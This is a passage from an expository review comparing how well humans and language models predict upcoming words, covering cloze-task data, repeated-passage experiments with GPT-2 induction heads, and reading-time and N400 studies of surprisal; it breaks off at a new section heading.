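In *Humans Diverge from Language Models When Predicting Spoken Language*, Botch and Finn (2024) found the opposite ranking, as people outperformed all nine models tested. One group of 150 people listened to a story from *The Moth*, a storytelling podcast, and another 150 read it word by word at the speed of the recording. Both groups guessed selected words. Listeners were the most accurate, followed by readers and then the models, which included the 48-layer version of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. Even people's wrong guesses were closer in meaning to the true word than the models' guesses were.

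Listeners could hear the speaker's intonation and rhythm, which the models did not have. That can't explain why readers also beat the models, but the choice of which words to test might. Botch and Finn tested only content words and excluded names, so a model whose best guess was "the" or "a" could never be right. Participants could have noticed this pattern as the story went on. The models had no such hint, and they were given only the previous 100 words, while people had followed the story from the beginning.

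Botch and Finn also appear to score the group's most common answer, because they define confidence as the probability of the top guess "by either humans or models". In the podcast experiment, scoring people this way raised their accuracy by nine percentage points. Botch and Finn's result supports the older finding that people are good at guessing content words, but it is weak evidence that a single reader would beat these models on every word of a text.

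### A passage shown several times

People and models differ most clearly when a text repeats. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) took five passages of roughly 40 to 100 words from transcripts of spoken stories. A hundred people read each passage two to four times in a row, seeing one word every 0.4 seconds. About every 13 words, the display stopped, showed the previous ten words and gave the participant ten seconds to type the next one. It showed the correct word after a wrong answer. Participants knew that the text would repeat, but not where, and they earned a bonus for good performance.

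The model was GPT-2-small. The researchers trained it further on other story transcripts so that it predicted whole words, as the participants did.

On the first showing, people and the model were about equally accurate. For one passage, the researchers also report how closely the two sets of scores matched from word to word:

| Showing | Correlation between people and GPT-2-small |
|---|---|
| First | 0.87 |
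| Second | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.05 |

The model's predictions were nearly perfect after a single showing, while people improved only modestly each time. The paper gives people's accuracies only in charts, which show that people guessed many common words such as "the" well from the start and got steadily better at the rest.

The change in accuracy is better evidence than the fall in correlation. Once the model gets nearly every word right, its scores barely vary, and the correlation depends on the few words it still misses. A correlation of 0.05 therefore mostly reflects that some words were still harder than others for people but no longer for the model. It does not mean that the model and people had begun to expect different words.

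The design even helped people, because half of each participant's prompts came at the same point in every showing. Someone who missed a word the first time had already seen the correction when the prompt came up again. The result doesn't seem to come from having to type answers. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), people who read a repeated passage speed up less than they would if they remembered it word for word.

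The tie on the first showing fits Roger's later doubts about the smallest models in the token game. But it comes from only five short passages, and the researchers chose the prompted words to balance common and rare ones, so the two might rank differently on ordinary running text.

### How GPT-2 copies the passage

A model such as GPT-2 uses components called attention heads to draw on earlier words. At each position, a head gives every word so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head passes on information from each word in proportion to its weight. GPT-2-small has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

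Some attention heads are induction heads, which complete patterns that have occurred before. One of the passages ends with "waiting for the light to change". When the model reaches "light" in the repeated passage, an induction head attends to the word that followed "light" the first time, which makes "to" a likely prediction.

When a 65-word passage repeats, the previous copy of the current word is 65 words back, so the word that followed it is 64 words back. On the third showing, another copy of that following word is 129 words back (2 × 65 − 1). Vaidya and colleagues found attention heads in layer 6 that put strong weight on exactly these positions. The pattern appeared abruptly there and continued to the last layer.

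This kind of copying does not depend on what the passage means, so it would also complete a repeated shopping list or a string of random words. In another test, without human participants, the researchers repeated 100 random stretches of text, 10 to 570 words long, that could begin or end in the middle of a phrase. Once a stretch had appeared only a few times, the model predicted it almost perfectly too.

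### Making the model forget

To make the model behave more like people, Vaidya and colleagues changed its attention so that it favoured recent words. They chose a power law, a curve that falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, because studies of human memory have found that forgetting follows one. After the change,

weight of a word k positions back ∝ exp(s + α × k^(−c))

Here s is the head's original score for that word, and α and c are numbers the researchers fitted for each head. In an example from the paper, α is 0.373 and c is almost exactly 1. The bonus for the previous word is then 0.373, which multiplies its weight by 1.45 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. In a repeated 65-word passage, the answer is 64 positions back, where the bonus is only 0.006 and has almost no effect.

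The researchers fitted these numbers to people's accuracy on one passage and tested the altered model on the other four. Changing layer 6 raised the model's correlation with people by 0.2 on the later showings and lowered it by only about 0.03 on the first. This made the model more human-like, but a large difference remained.

The change also made the model worse at predicting ordinary stories without repeated passages:

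| Layer changed | Rise in perplexity | Extra log loss per word |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest and latest layers | about 10% | 0.14 bits |
| Layer 9 | about 15% | 0.20 bits |
| Layer 6 | more than 40% | more than 0.49 bits |

Vaidya and colleagues considered layer 9 the best layer to change, since it gave the largest improvement on repeated text with a modest rise in perplexity. They concluded from this rise that at least part of the model's general skill at prediction comes from superhuman recall.

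That is plausible, but the figures don't show how large a part exact recall plays. Favouring recent words weakens not only copying but every other use of distant text, such as keeping track of the topic or the speaker. The researchers also altered a finished model without retraining it on ordinary text, so some of the damage may come from disrupting a network that had learned to work without the change. And the match with people improved somewhat whichever layer they changed, including layers before the one where copying begins. A model trained from the start with a limited memory would give a better estimate of what exact recall contributes.

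### Recall in ordinary text

Few texts repeat whole passages, but most repeat names and phrases. Suppose an article mentions a Dr Szymanska once and returns to her three paragraphs later. After "Dr", a model that copies the name might give it a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.15 bits. A reader may know which doctor the writer means and what she did, but not remember her name. If that reader gives the name a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 10 bits. The model predicts this word better because it can copy the name, but the reader may understand the article just as well.

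Current models still have much better recall than people. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All the models, even small ones with eight billion parameters, were close to perfect. They could repeat lists of up to 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. Telling the models to respond like a human participant did not change their digit scores, which is one reason some researchers want to limit models' memory directly.

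How much of a model's lead comes from recall depends on what people can see when they guess. A participant who could look back at the first showing of a repeated passage would have found the answer there. Goldstein and colleagues' participants saw only ten words at a time, while GPT-2 had up to 1,024 tokens, so some of its lead over the typical participant could come from recall. The Redwood players could look back at the earlier text, though this took some time and effort, so recall is a weaker explanation for their low scores.

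In the Ukrainian letter experiment, people and models had the same short context from a single sentence, so recall of earlier text is even less likely to explain the larger models' lead.

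## Human cloze answers compared with model probabilities

In a cloze task, many people supply the next word at the same point in a text, and the share who give a particular word is its cloze probability. Researchers can compare the full distribution of answers with a model's probabilities, instead of comparing only the best guesses. Psychologists collect these answers mainly to predict how long readers spend on a word. The answers also help test whether a model gives high probability to the words people would say and, separately, to the words the text contains, since a model could predict the text perfectly without matching people's answers.

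### One person's expectations and a group's answers

Suppose 100 people read "After a cup of" and supply the next word. Very different groups could give the same answers:

| What the people expect | How they answer | Share for "coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| All give "coffee" 0.6 and "tea" 0.4 | Each picks at random with those probabilities | about 60% |
| All give "coffee" 0.6 and "tea" 0.4 | Each names the likelier word | 100% |
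| 60 are certain of "coffee", 40 of "tea" | Each names the word they are certain of | 60% |

The first and third groups have the same pooled shares, although everyone in the third is certain of their answer. If the next word is "coffee", every member of the first group has a loss of 0.74 bits. In the third group, 60 people have zero loss and 40 have infinite loss. The pooled shares give a loss of 0.74 bits for both groups, so they don't measure how well any single reader predicts.

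Psychologists usually assume that everyone has the same probabilities and answers in the way the first row describes. Smith and Levy (2011) point out in *Cloze but no cigar* that nobody knows whether people answer this way. The task is somewhat unnatural, and it is slow enough to give people time to reflect and use strategies.

Cloze distributions are also coarse. With 40 answers, the smallest nonzero share a word can have is 2.5%, and a word that 1% of the population would give will be missing about two-thirds of the time. Researchers could need answers from many millions of people to reliably distinguish the probabilities of two rare words, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*.

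### Matching people and matching text

It is hard to compare people's answers with the true distribution of text, because a long passage usually has only one real continuation. Smith and Levy avoided this problem with 300 sentence openings of just four words. Each opening occurred at least 250 times in a trillion words of web text, so they could count what came next. They then had 134 students type a natural continuation of each opening. (They had excluded six others who admitted to looking up continuations on Google.)

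| Opening | Next word | Share in web text | Share of people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key… | role | 94% | 42% |
| After a cup of… | coffee | 39.6% | 28% |
| | tea | 39.1% | 61% |
| In the winter and… | spring | 66% | 40% |
| | summer | 4.2% | 32% |
| | fall | 2.3% | 19% |
| It usually takes the… | form | 34% | 1.5% |
| | shape | 23% | none |
| | cake | none | 8.3% |

The correlation between the two sets of shares was 0.52 on a logarithmic scale. It was 0.59 when Smith and Levy used 89 billion words from American books instead of the web.

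A model that copied the students perfectly would predict web text badly. After "He played a key", its loss would be 1.25 bits whenever "role" came next, compared with 0.09 bits for a model that matched the text. After "It usually takes the", it would give "shape" a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite whenever "shape" came next, which happens in almost a quarter of cases.

Smith and Levy described the departures with a formula. Leaving out some details, it is

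share of answers ∝ (share in text)^0.79 × preference for the word

An exponent of 1 would mean that people's answers followed the text, apart from their preferences for certain words. An exponent below 1 makes the distribution flatter. For example, if two words follow an opening 90% and 10% of the time, the exponent alone changes this to 85% and 15%. The flattening was stronger where one word was much more likely than the others in the text.

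People also preferred words that were familiar, concrete or closely associated with a word in the opening. That may explain why people continued "In the winter and" with "fall". "Winter" brings "fall" to mind, even though writers usually write "fall and winter".

Smith and Levy suggest that the flatter answers could mean people are less certain about upcoming words than an ideal predictor would be. But disagreement can also flatten a group's answers even if each person is certain, as in the third row of the "coffee" example. The instructions could matter too, since the students had to continue a sentence naturally rather than guess what web pages say.

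Factual knowledge can also make a model better at predicting text but less like a human reader. In an example from *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, the text continues with the name of the astronomer Carrington. Meta's Llama 3 gave high probabilities to several astronomers' names, including the correct one. A model that knew fewer astronomers would probably be more like an average reader and worse at predicting the text.

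Botch and Finn (2024), in *Human predictions of spoken language are more accurate…*, report that people who listened to a story predicted it more accurately than people who read it, and that the models' predictions were closer to the readers' than to the listeners'.

### How often people guess the words of ordinary passages

Smith and Levy selected openings that mostly lead to content words, so their results don't show how well people predict running text. The Provo corpus has data on this. For *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, Luke and Christianson (2016) took 55 passages of about 50 words from news articles, science magazines and fiction, and asked 470 people to type the word they thought would come next. Each participant worked through five passages, and about 40 people answered at each of 2,689 positions.

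| | Content words | Function words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share who gave the real word | 13% | 30% | 22% |
| Positions where the most common answer was right | 21% | 40% | 30% |
| Positions where over 67% gave the real word | 5% | 19% | 11% |

The typical participant guessed 22% of all words correctly, compared with 28% in the podcast experiment. The group's most common answer was right eight percentage points more often than the average participant's, about the same gain as in the podcast experiment.

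Adjectives were the hardest kind of word to predict, with an average of 7%. Readers rarely expect a particular adjective, perhaps because writers can leave adjectives out, while nouns and verbs are usually necessary.

Many wrong answers were still close to the real word in part of speech or meaning. When the real word was a noun, 72% of the answers were nouns, and the figure for verbs was the same. Luke and Christianson also found that wrong answers tended to be related in meaning to the real word, such as "procedure" instead of "process". Counting only exact matches therefore misses much of what people had worked out, as it did in the token game.

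### Pythia and 3,085 sentence openings

In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) tested how well models match people. They used data from Peelle and colleagues (2020), who had published at least 100 human answers for each of 3,085 sentence openings, most of them seven to ten words long. The models were Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same data.

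One opening was "He hated bees and feared encountering a". These are the five most common human answers and the top five predictions of three models, in order. The row for the smallest model comes from this study's predecessor, *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024).

| Source | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
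|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | hive | swarm | bee | nest | wasp |
| Pythia, 70 million | lot | swarm | bee | new | threat |
| Pythia, 160 million | swarm | bee | new | pest | h |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | swarm | bee | h | was | colony |

The "h" and "was" are probably the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp". If so, the smallest of these models has two of the people's five answers among its top five, the middle one has three and the largest has four. None of the models ranks "hive" first.

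A version of the largest model, trained on data without duplicate documents, matched people best. Jacobs and Grobol compared its probabilities with the share of people who gave each answer and found a rank correlation of about 0.48, where 1 would mean the two orders were identical.

The model gave many human answers only about half their cloze probability. Words that three quarters of people gave received an average probability of about 0.25 from the model. The match was reasonably good for words that one person in a hundred gave and for words that everybody gave.

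These figures make the model look slightly better than it is. Jacobs and Grobol used the probability of only the first token of each answer, so the probability recorded for "hive" is that of "h", which also includes the probability of "hornet". About half of the answers were a single token, and the problem is much smaller for those.

Some of the missing probability may have gone to words that could not end the sentence. Jacobs and colleagues described the task in 2024 as supplying a final word, whereas Jacobs and Grobol describe it as typing the next word. Participants who thought they were finishing the sentence had no reason to answer "new", but a model's input doesn't indicate that the next word is the last, so the model can assign probability to "new" as part of "a new swarm".

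Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the model's probabilities for the words people gave so that they added up to 1. The model still gave most human answers too little probability, but the shortfall disappeared for the most popular ones, and the model may even have given them slightly too much. This suggests that much of the shortfall for popular answers arose because the model had put probability on words nobody gave.

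The low probabilities also don't show that the model would predict text badly. Psychologists wrote these sentences for experiments, so there is no collection of real continuations to check the model against. If "hive" followed the opening about bees less often in real text than in people's answers, a model that matched those answers would predict text worse. In Smith and Levy's experiment the difference was often reversed, and people gave the most common continuation less often than it appeared in text. This may be because many of Smith and Levy's openings begin stock phrases, such as "played a key role", while psychologists often write openings whose meaning points to a particular ending.

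### Why larger models match people better

The larger models came closer to the human answers in the bee example and, in general, across all 3,085 openings. Jacobs and Grobol attribute this partly to larger models relying less on short word sequences. They scored each possible next word by how often it followed the same few words in Wikipedia. The rank correlation between these scores and a model's probabilities was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. For people's answers it was only 0.18, so a model that relies less on short word sequences can come closer to those answers.

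It is less clear whether larger models also choose words closer in meaning to people's answers. For each word, Jacobs and Grobol found its 20 nearest neighbours in meaning, once from the openings where people gave the word and once from those where a model did. The overlap was 48.7% for the model with 70 million parameters and 49.8% for the one with 2.8 billion, which in both cases means about 13 of the 20 neighbours were the same. They used the largest Pythia model to measure meaning in every case, which probably makes all the overlaps look more alike.

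In the 2024 study, the rank correlation stayed below 0.5 at every model size and improved little beyond 410 million parameters. The top prediction of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model was the most common human answer for only 28% of openings. GPT-2's top prediction had matched the most common human answer at 49% of positions in the podcast, but a podcast contains many function words, which are easier to agree on.

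Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, examined three models of about this size using the same 3,085 openings. They converted the internal state after each layer into next-word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. The match with people generally improved from layer to layer and was best at the last one, where Pythia's rank correlation with people was 0.45 and its ordinary correlation was 0.43. The ordinary correlation between Pythia and GPT-2 was 0.92, so the two models were far more like each other than like people.

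Part of that contrast comes from noise in the human data. If 1% of people would give a particular word, then in a sample of 100 there is a 37% chance that nobody gives it, a 37% chance that one person does, and a 26% chance that at least two do. Model probabilities don't have this sampling noise. People gave about 17 different answers to each opening, many of them presumably given by only one or two people, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found the weakest agreement on the rarer words. To interpret a correlation of 0.45 or 0.48, we would need to know how well the answers of one group of 100 people predict those of another.

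### How far people differ from one another

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, made this comparison with the Provo corpus. They measured the distance between two distributions p and q as

distance = ½ × Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

where the sum covers every word w in either distribution. The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no words in common. After "In the winter and", the distance between web text and the answers of Smith and Levy's students was at least 0.44, so even a perfect predictor of web text would have looked quite unlike the students.

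Ilia and Aziz split the answers at each position into two halves and compared them. They then compared words drawn from each model with the human answers:

| Compared with people's answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Other half of the people | 0.42 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 |
| GPT-2, small version | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 separate times | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 words | 0.82 |

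The two halves differ so much because each has only about 20 answers. A perfect model of the population would score below 0.42, since only the human answers would have sampling noise. GPT-2 was therefore clearly different from people. Ilia and Aziz estimated that they would have to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to match the agreement between the two halves. The model did worst where people disagreed most, and much better where grammar allowed few options.

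BLOOM's narrow lead over GPT-2 probably understates the effect of model size. To save computing time, the researchers drew only 40 words from BLOOM at each position, compared with 1,000 from GPT-2, so BLOOM's figure is noisier.

ChatGPT was furthest from the human answers, although it was more capable than GPT-2. Its answers hardly varied when the researchers repeated the question. They got more variety by asking for 40 words at once, but a list gives every word the same weight, however often people choose it. The result fits the earlier point that tuning a model to give good answers moves its probabilities away from the distribution of human text.

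### Pooled answers as predictions of the real text

The Provo passages have real next words, unlike the openings written by psychologists, so one can score the human distribution and a model's as predictions of the same text. Ilia and Aziz made a similar comparison by measuring calibration. They took the share of people who gave the most common answer as the group's confidence, and checked how often that answer was the real word. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.14 for people, 0.02 for GPT-2, 0.07 for BLOOM, and 0.45 for ChatGPT, which they asked 40 separate times.

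The probability GPT-2 gave its top word was thus a much better guide to the text than the level of agreement among people. Ilia and Aziz distrust this measure because most models score higher on it than people, whom they take as the standard. Their objection is good if the aim is to match people, but it doesn't apply if the aim is to predict the text.

The measure has other weaknesses as a way to compare predictors. It covers only the favourite word, and it ignores how often a predictor is right. Someone who always guessed "the" with 6% confidence, and was right 6% of the time, would get a perfect score. Small samples also make the favourite look more popular than it is. If two words are equally popular and 40 people answer, the leading word gets 56% of the answers on average, rather than 50%. This sampling bias affects people and BLOOM much more than GPT-2.

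Log loss would avoid these weaknesses, but it is infinite whenever nobody gave the real word, and Luke and Christianson found such cases very common. The average share of 22% gives only a lower limit on pooled human log loss of 2.2 bits per word (a perplexity of 4.5). The true figure must be considerably higher because the shares vary so much.

Researchers therefore have to give unseen words a small probability. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, use

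probability = (C + 1) ÷ (N + V)

where C is the number of people who gave the word, N is the number of answers, and V is a constant. They tried values of V from 50 to 2,000, which made little difference to their own aim of predicting reading times. For log loss the choice would decide the result. With 40 answers, raising V from 200 to 2,000 adds 3.1 bits at every position and multiplies the perplexity by 8.5.

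Another part of their method offers a way out. To make GPT-2 as coarse as the human data, Nair and Oh drew as many words from it at each position as there were human answers, and applied the same formula to both. If one scored both sets against the real text in this way, N and V would cancel:

human loss − model loss = average of log₂ [(C_model + 1) ÷ (C_human + 1)]

C_model is the number of times the real word appears among the model's draws, and C_human is the number of times it appears among the people's answers. A positive result would mean that the model predicted the text better than the pooled group. This comparison would not capture the model's finer distinctions between rare words or measure how well a single reader predicts, but nobody would have to state odds or guess in tokens. It would need no new participants, because the human answers for the Provo passages already exist.

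## What reading times and brain responses say about unspoken predictions

The experiments described so far asked people to state guesses or odds. A commenter on *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* objected that such answers can't show how well the brain predicts text, because readers may have expectations they can't report. Psychologists look for these expectations in the time readers spend on each word and in the electrical activity of their brains. The results suggest that people's expectations are more detailed than their guesses, but they don't suggest that people predict text as well as large models do.

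### The objection from unconscious prediction

The commenter argued that much of the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, so its language regions probably compute something like next-word probabilities. The token games don't directly measure these probabilities. A player has to read a snippet on a web page, think about it deliberately and type a guess or a percentage, with very little practice, while a model's output probabilities are scored as they are. The commenter compared this to giving GPT-3 a robot body and a camera and making it play on the same website without further training. GPT-3 would fail, but that would not show that it was bad at predicting text.

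The participant who brought up calculators replied that each side should use an interface that suits it, and that the score counts if it holds across the whole range of text people might want predicted. A model that had only memorised its training text would fail this condition.

The objector answered that people care about next-token prediction only because a system that learns it also picks up reading, writing and mathematics, and that people were much better at those skills than the models of 2022. A good proofreader might still score terribly in the prediction game. The objector therefore proposed estimating human perplexity as the perplexity at which a language model performs such skills as well as people do. By this measure, the objector expected people to be somewhere between equal to the models of the time and much better.

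This proposal assumes that people acquire their skills as language models do, by becoming very good at predicting text. One critic in the thread pointed out that people may do mathematics by other means. Another suggested that people could be much better than GPT-3 at predicting what a writer is getting at and much worse at predicting the exact wording. Log loss depends heavily on wording, so in that case no part of the brain would have a lower perplexity than GPT-3. The objector replied that the brain can't easily tell which details will matter later. That is a reason to expect the brain to learn something about wording, but not a reason to expect it to learn as much as a model does.

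### Measuring expectations without asking for them

People read a word faster when the context makes it likely. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) wrote sentences to test this, such as "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear glasses in class" and "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear glasses in class". In cloze tasks, about 91% of people supplied the target word in sentences like the first and about 1% in sentences like the second.

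Researchers commonly time readers in two ways. In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera follows the reader's gaze. The first-pass duration of a word runs from when the eyes reach it until they leave it in either direction. The go-past duration runs until the eyes move past it to the right, so it includes any time spent rereading earlier words.

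The N400 is a negative swing in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is large by default and smaller when the preceding text has made the word easier to process. It comes too early to depend on the slow reflection that a cloze task allows.

To compare cloze answers with a model, researchers first predict reading times from simple properties such as the length of each word and its position in the sentence. They then add surprisal:

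reading time = baseline + b × surprisal

Surprisal can be calculated from the share of people who gave the word or from a language model's probability for it. The researchers choose the value of b, the extra reading time per bit of surprisal, that best fits the reading times. The better source of surprisal is the one that improves the fit more.

### GPT-2 against cloze answers

Nair and Oh made this comparison with GPT-2-small and four sets of English reading data. The cloze answers came from about 40 to 90 people per word.

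| Data | Text | Readers | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brothers and Kuperberg | 216 sets of three sentences, like those about glasses | 216 | Self-paced |
| Provo corpus | 55 short passages | 84 | First-pass, go-past |
| UCL, self-paced | 361 sentences from novels by aspiring authors | 117 | Self-paced |
| UCL, eye tracking | 205 of the same sentences | 48 | First-pass, go-past |

On the four eye-tracking measures, adding GPT-2's surprisal to cloze surprisal improved predictions of reading times, while adding cloze surprisal to GPT-2's did not. On the two self-paced reading measures, there was no significant difference, and neither source predicted the times very well.

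Cloze answers also worked much better as surprisal than as plain shares. In one comparison, the improvement in fit (measured in log likelihood) rose from 92 to 150. Surprisal is logarithmic, so the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 counts as much as the step from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. If reading times follow this scale, they depend on differences between unlikely words, which a few dozen typed answers can hardly measure.

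To find out where GPT-2's advantage came from, Nair and Oh made its probabilities worse in three ways:

- **Resolution.** They gave GPT-2 only as many draws as there were human answers, as described earlier, so most unlikely words got the same score.
- **Similar words.** They sorted GPT-2's tokens into 80 groups by similarity and gave every token the total probability of its group. If "couch" and "sofa" are in the same group, they become equally likely.
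- **Rare words.** They took away GPT-2's probabilities for all tokens that occur less than about once in 100,000 words, and gave all of these tokens the same small value.

Each change made the fit significantly worse overall. The drop was clearest in the Provo eye-tracking data, where cloze surprisal now contained information that the altered GPT-2 lacked. The effects on the UCL eye-tracking data were smaller. Those sentences contain only common words, so the change to rare words could have little effect.

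The result for resolution is the most informative. When limited to a few dozen samples, GPT-2 no longer predicted reading times better than cloze answers did. Much of its advantage may therefore come from the small number of people in cloze studies, and answers from many more people might predict reading times better.

It is less clear whether readers distinguish between near-synonyms. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so dividing them into 80 groups puts more than 600 in each on average. One group contained "leg", "heart" and "tongue", and another contained "day", "Thursday" and "February". Merging such words removes far more than the difference between "couch" and "sofa". Nair and Oh found the same pattern with up to 1,000 groups, but even those average about 50 tokens each.

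Nair and Oh also tried to improve the human data by giving credit for near misses, so that "sofa" would count as more expected if people had answered "couch". The resulting scores predicted reading times poorly. Collecting more answers would not solve every problem, because people in a cloze task have time to reflect and must produce a word themselves. They suggest adding time limits. They also caution that GPT-2's probabilities might track reading times for reasons unrelated to human prediction.

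### The N400

In *So Cloze yet so Far*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021) made a similar comparison for brain responses. They used recordings of 25,849 trials from an earlier experiment in which 334 people at nine British laboratories read sentences one word at a time. They measured the strength of the N400 as the average voltage at six electrodes between 200 and 500 milliseconds after a noun appeared.

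The researchers tried to favor cloze answers in the comparison. The original experiment had been designed to show the effect of cloze probability, and they removed every noun that nobody had supplied in the cloze task. They also tested cloze answers in two forms, as the share of people who gave each noun and as surprisal. Even so, three of the eight language models, GPT-3, RoBERTa and ALBERT, matched the N400 more closely than the cloze answers did. RoBERTa and ALBERT normally fill gaps using the text on both sides, but in this test they had only the words before the noun.

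Sampling noise probably explains part of this result too. Only 30 people completed each sentence. If half of all readers would supply a certain noun, the share in a sample of 30 could easily be from 32% to 68%. The N400 in this study followed the models' probabilities more closely than it followed 30 people's answers, but a much larger cloze sample might have predicted the N400 as well as the models did.

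Still, the N400 supports part of the objection. This brain response to a word occurs within half a second, and its size carries information that a typical cloze sample misses.

### When better predictors fit readers worse

GPT-2-small suited Nair and Oh's test because it is small. In studies up to about 2021, language models that predicted text better also fit reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse with 17 newer models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading data were self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In both datasets, each larger model in a family fit worse than the one before.

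Oh and Schuler then looked at which words caused the problem. Readers spent more time on nouns, including names, and on adjectives than the models' surprisal implied, and the shortfall grew with model size. The regression compensated by predicting too much time on function words such as conjunctions.

The amount of training seems to matter more than model size. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied the two separately. Surprisal from most models of current sizes fit human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and the fit got worse with further training.

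*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, by Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen, plots many models' accuracy against their fit to the same two sets of reading data. As accuracy rises, the fit improves, peaks and then declines. The earlier studies found the opposite trend because they used weak models that fall before the peak, while most recent models are past it. Oh worked on all of these reading-time studies, but Shain and colleagues (2024), whom Oh and Linzen cite, found the same decline.

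Jacobs and Grobol found no such reversal for cloze answers, which larger Pythia models matched better, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters. They suggest that a larger memory helps a model find words that fit the meaning of a sentence, but makes it less sensitive to simpler information that matters for recognising words. If so, cloze answers and reading times reflect partly different processes, so reading times are not just a cleaner measure of the same prediction. The short test material may also contribute, since openings of seven to ten words give a model almost no earlier text to recall.

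### Explanations and remedies

Oh and Linzen attribute the decline to two kinds of memory. The first is knowledge from training, as in the example of the astronomer Carrington. A name slows down readers who never learned it or have forgotten it, even where a model predicts it. The same applies to idioms from unfamiliar dialects and to famous documents that models can reproduce from memory. By their figures, a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. They also cite a study in which some training on biology and physics textbooks helped models match readers who knew those subjects, but too much made the match worse.

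The other kind is memory for the text at hand. The experiments with repeated passages showed that this memory is far better in models than in people. In several studies, making models favour recent words improved their fit to reading times. But Thamma and Heilbron (2025) found that a human-like fading memory helped a model learn language but made it worse at predicting reading times.

Memory may also explain why models underestimate how hard some confusing sentences are for people. In "The old man the boat", most readers take "man" for a noun and have to start again when they realise that it is the verb. Models predict only mild difficulty there, perhaps because they can keep track of several readings of a sentence at once. But readers may also slow down because reinterpreting a sentence takes effort, however likely the next word was. In that case, even a perfect measure of their expectations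 would not predict their reading times.

Oh and Linzen propose several ways to make models more like readers:

- train them on 100 million words or less, as teams do in a yearly competition called the BabyLM Challenge
- reward them for predicting words close in meaning to the right one
- remove facts that most readers do not know
- let their memory of earlier words fade, or use recurrent networks, which have to compress everything they have read into a summary of fixed size

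Another remedy, temperature scaling, needs no new training. It flattens a model's probabilities with the formula

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

where T is a number above 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.67 and 0.33. Smith and Levy's exponent of 0.79 for cloze answers is the same operation with a T of about 1.27. According to Oh and Linzen, temperature scaling has improved the fit to human data.

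They call the evidence for their explanation observational and preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory, so they also recommend new experiments with people. One would time readers on sentences about real people and places, then ask the readers whether they already knew the facts. Another would have readers remember a list or a character's name, and vary how much text they read before it is mentioned again.

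### Why a good fit gives no human perplexity

People's expectations probably contain more information than their guesses. But more detailed expectations are not necessarily more accurate, and fitting surprisal to reading times cannot show how accurate they are, because the number of milliseconds per bit is a free parameter in the fit.

Suppose two readers take 220, 240 and 260 milliseconds over the same three words:

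| | Surprisal of the three words | Time per bit | Log loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 1, 3 and 5 bits | 10 ms | 3 bits | 8 |
| Reader B | 2, 6 and 10 bits | 5 ms | 6 bits | 64 |

With a baseline of 210 milliseconds, both rows give these times. A model with surprisals of 1, 3 and 5 bits would fit both readers' times perfectly, although reader B predicts the text far worse than the model does. To tell the readers apart, we would need to know how much each one slows down per bit of surprisal, which requires already knowing their surprisal. The same problem applies to the N400, which is measured as a voltage instead of a time.

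Temperature scaling does not solve this problem. Dividing every surprisal by T does not change the fit, because the regression multiplies the coefficient b by T to compensate. Any improvement must come from the other effect of flattening the probabilities, which adds the most surprisal where many different words are possible. The better fit might mean only that readers slow down at such points.

The best-fitting models in different families can have different perplexities, so the best fit doesn't establish human perplexity or show that models on the falling side of the curve have overtaken people. The smallest OPT model generally predicted the reading texts better than GPT-2-small did, and it also fit the reading times better. The best fit identifies the model whose surprisal is distributed most like a reader's, but the overall level of surprisal can still differ.

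The decline does count against the objector's stronger claim, that the brain may predict text as well as the models or much better. If readers' unspoken predictions were as good as a large model's, names that the model expected should not slow readers as much as they do. Rare names may take longer to recognise even when readers expect them, and this could explain some of the delay. But when Oh and colleagues (2022) included word frequency in the baseline, the larger GPT-2 models still fit reading times worse, so rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This evidence is strongest for words that depend on factual knowledge and much weaker for ordinary wording.

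## Whether a model that out-predicts readers exceeds the authors

Researchers can compare a model with a person in three ways. They can have both predict a text that neither has seen, have the model and an author predict the author's own next word, or have the model and a person each write something and a judge decide whose text is better. The experiments with letters, tokens and cloze answers all compared models with readers. The 2017 study in which people rated sentence endings came closest to comparing models with writers, but its models were older than GPT-2 and its raters judged only whether single sentences looked human.

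A model can out-predict readers without exceeding authors. An author has information that no reader has, and a text can be badly written in ways that barely affect log loss.

### What the author knows

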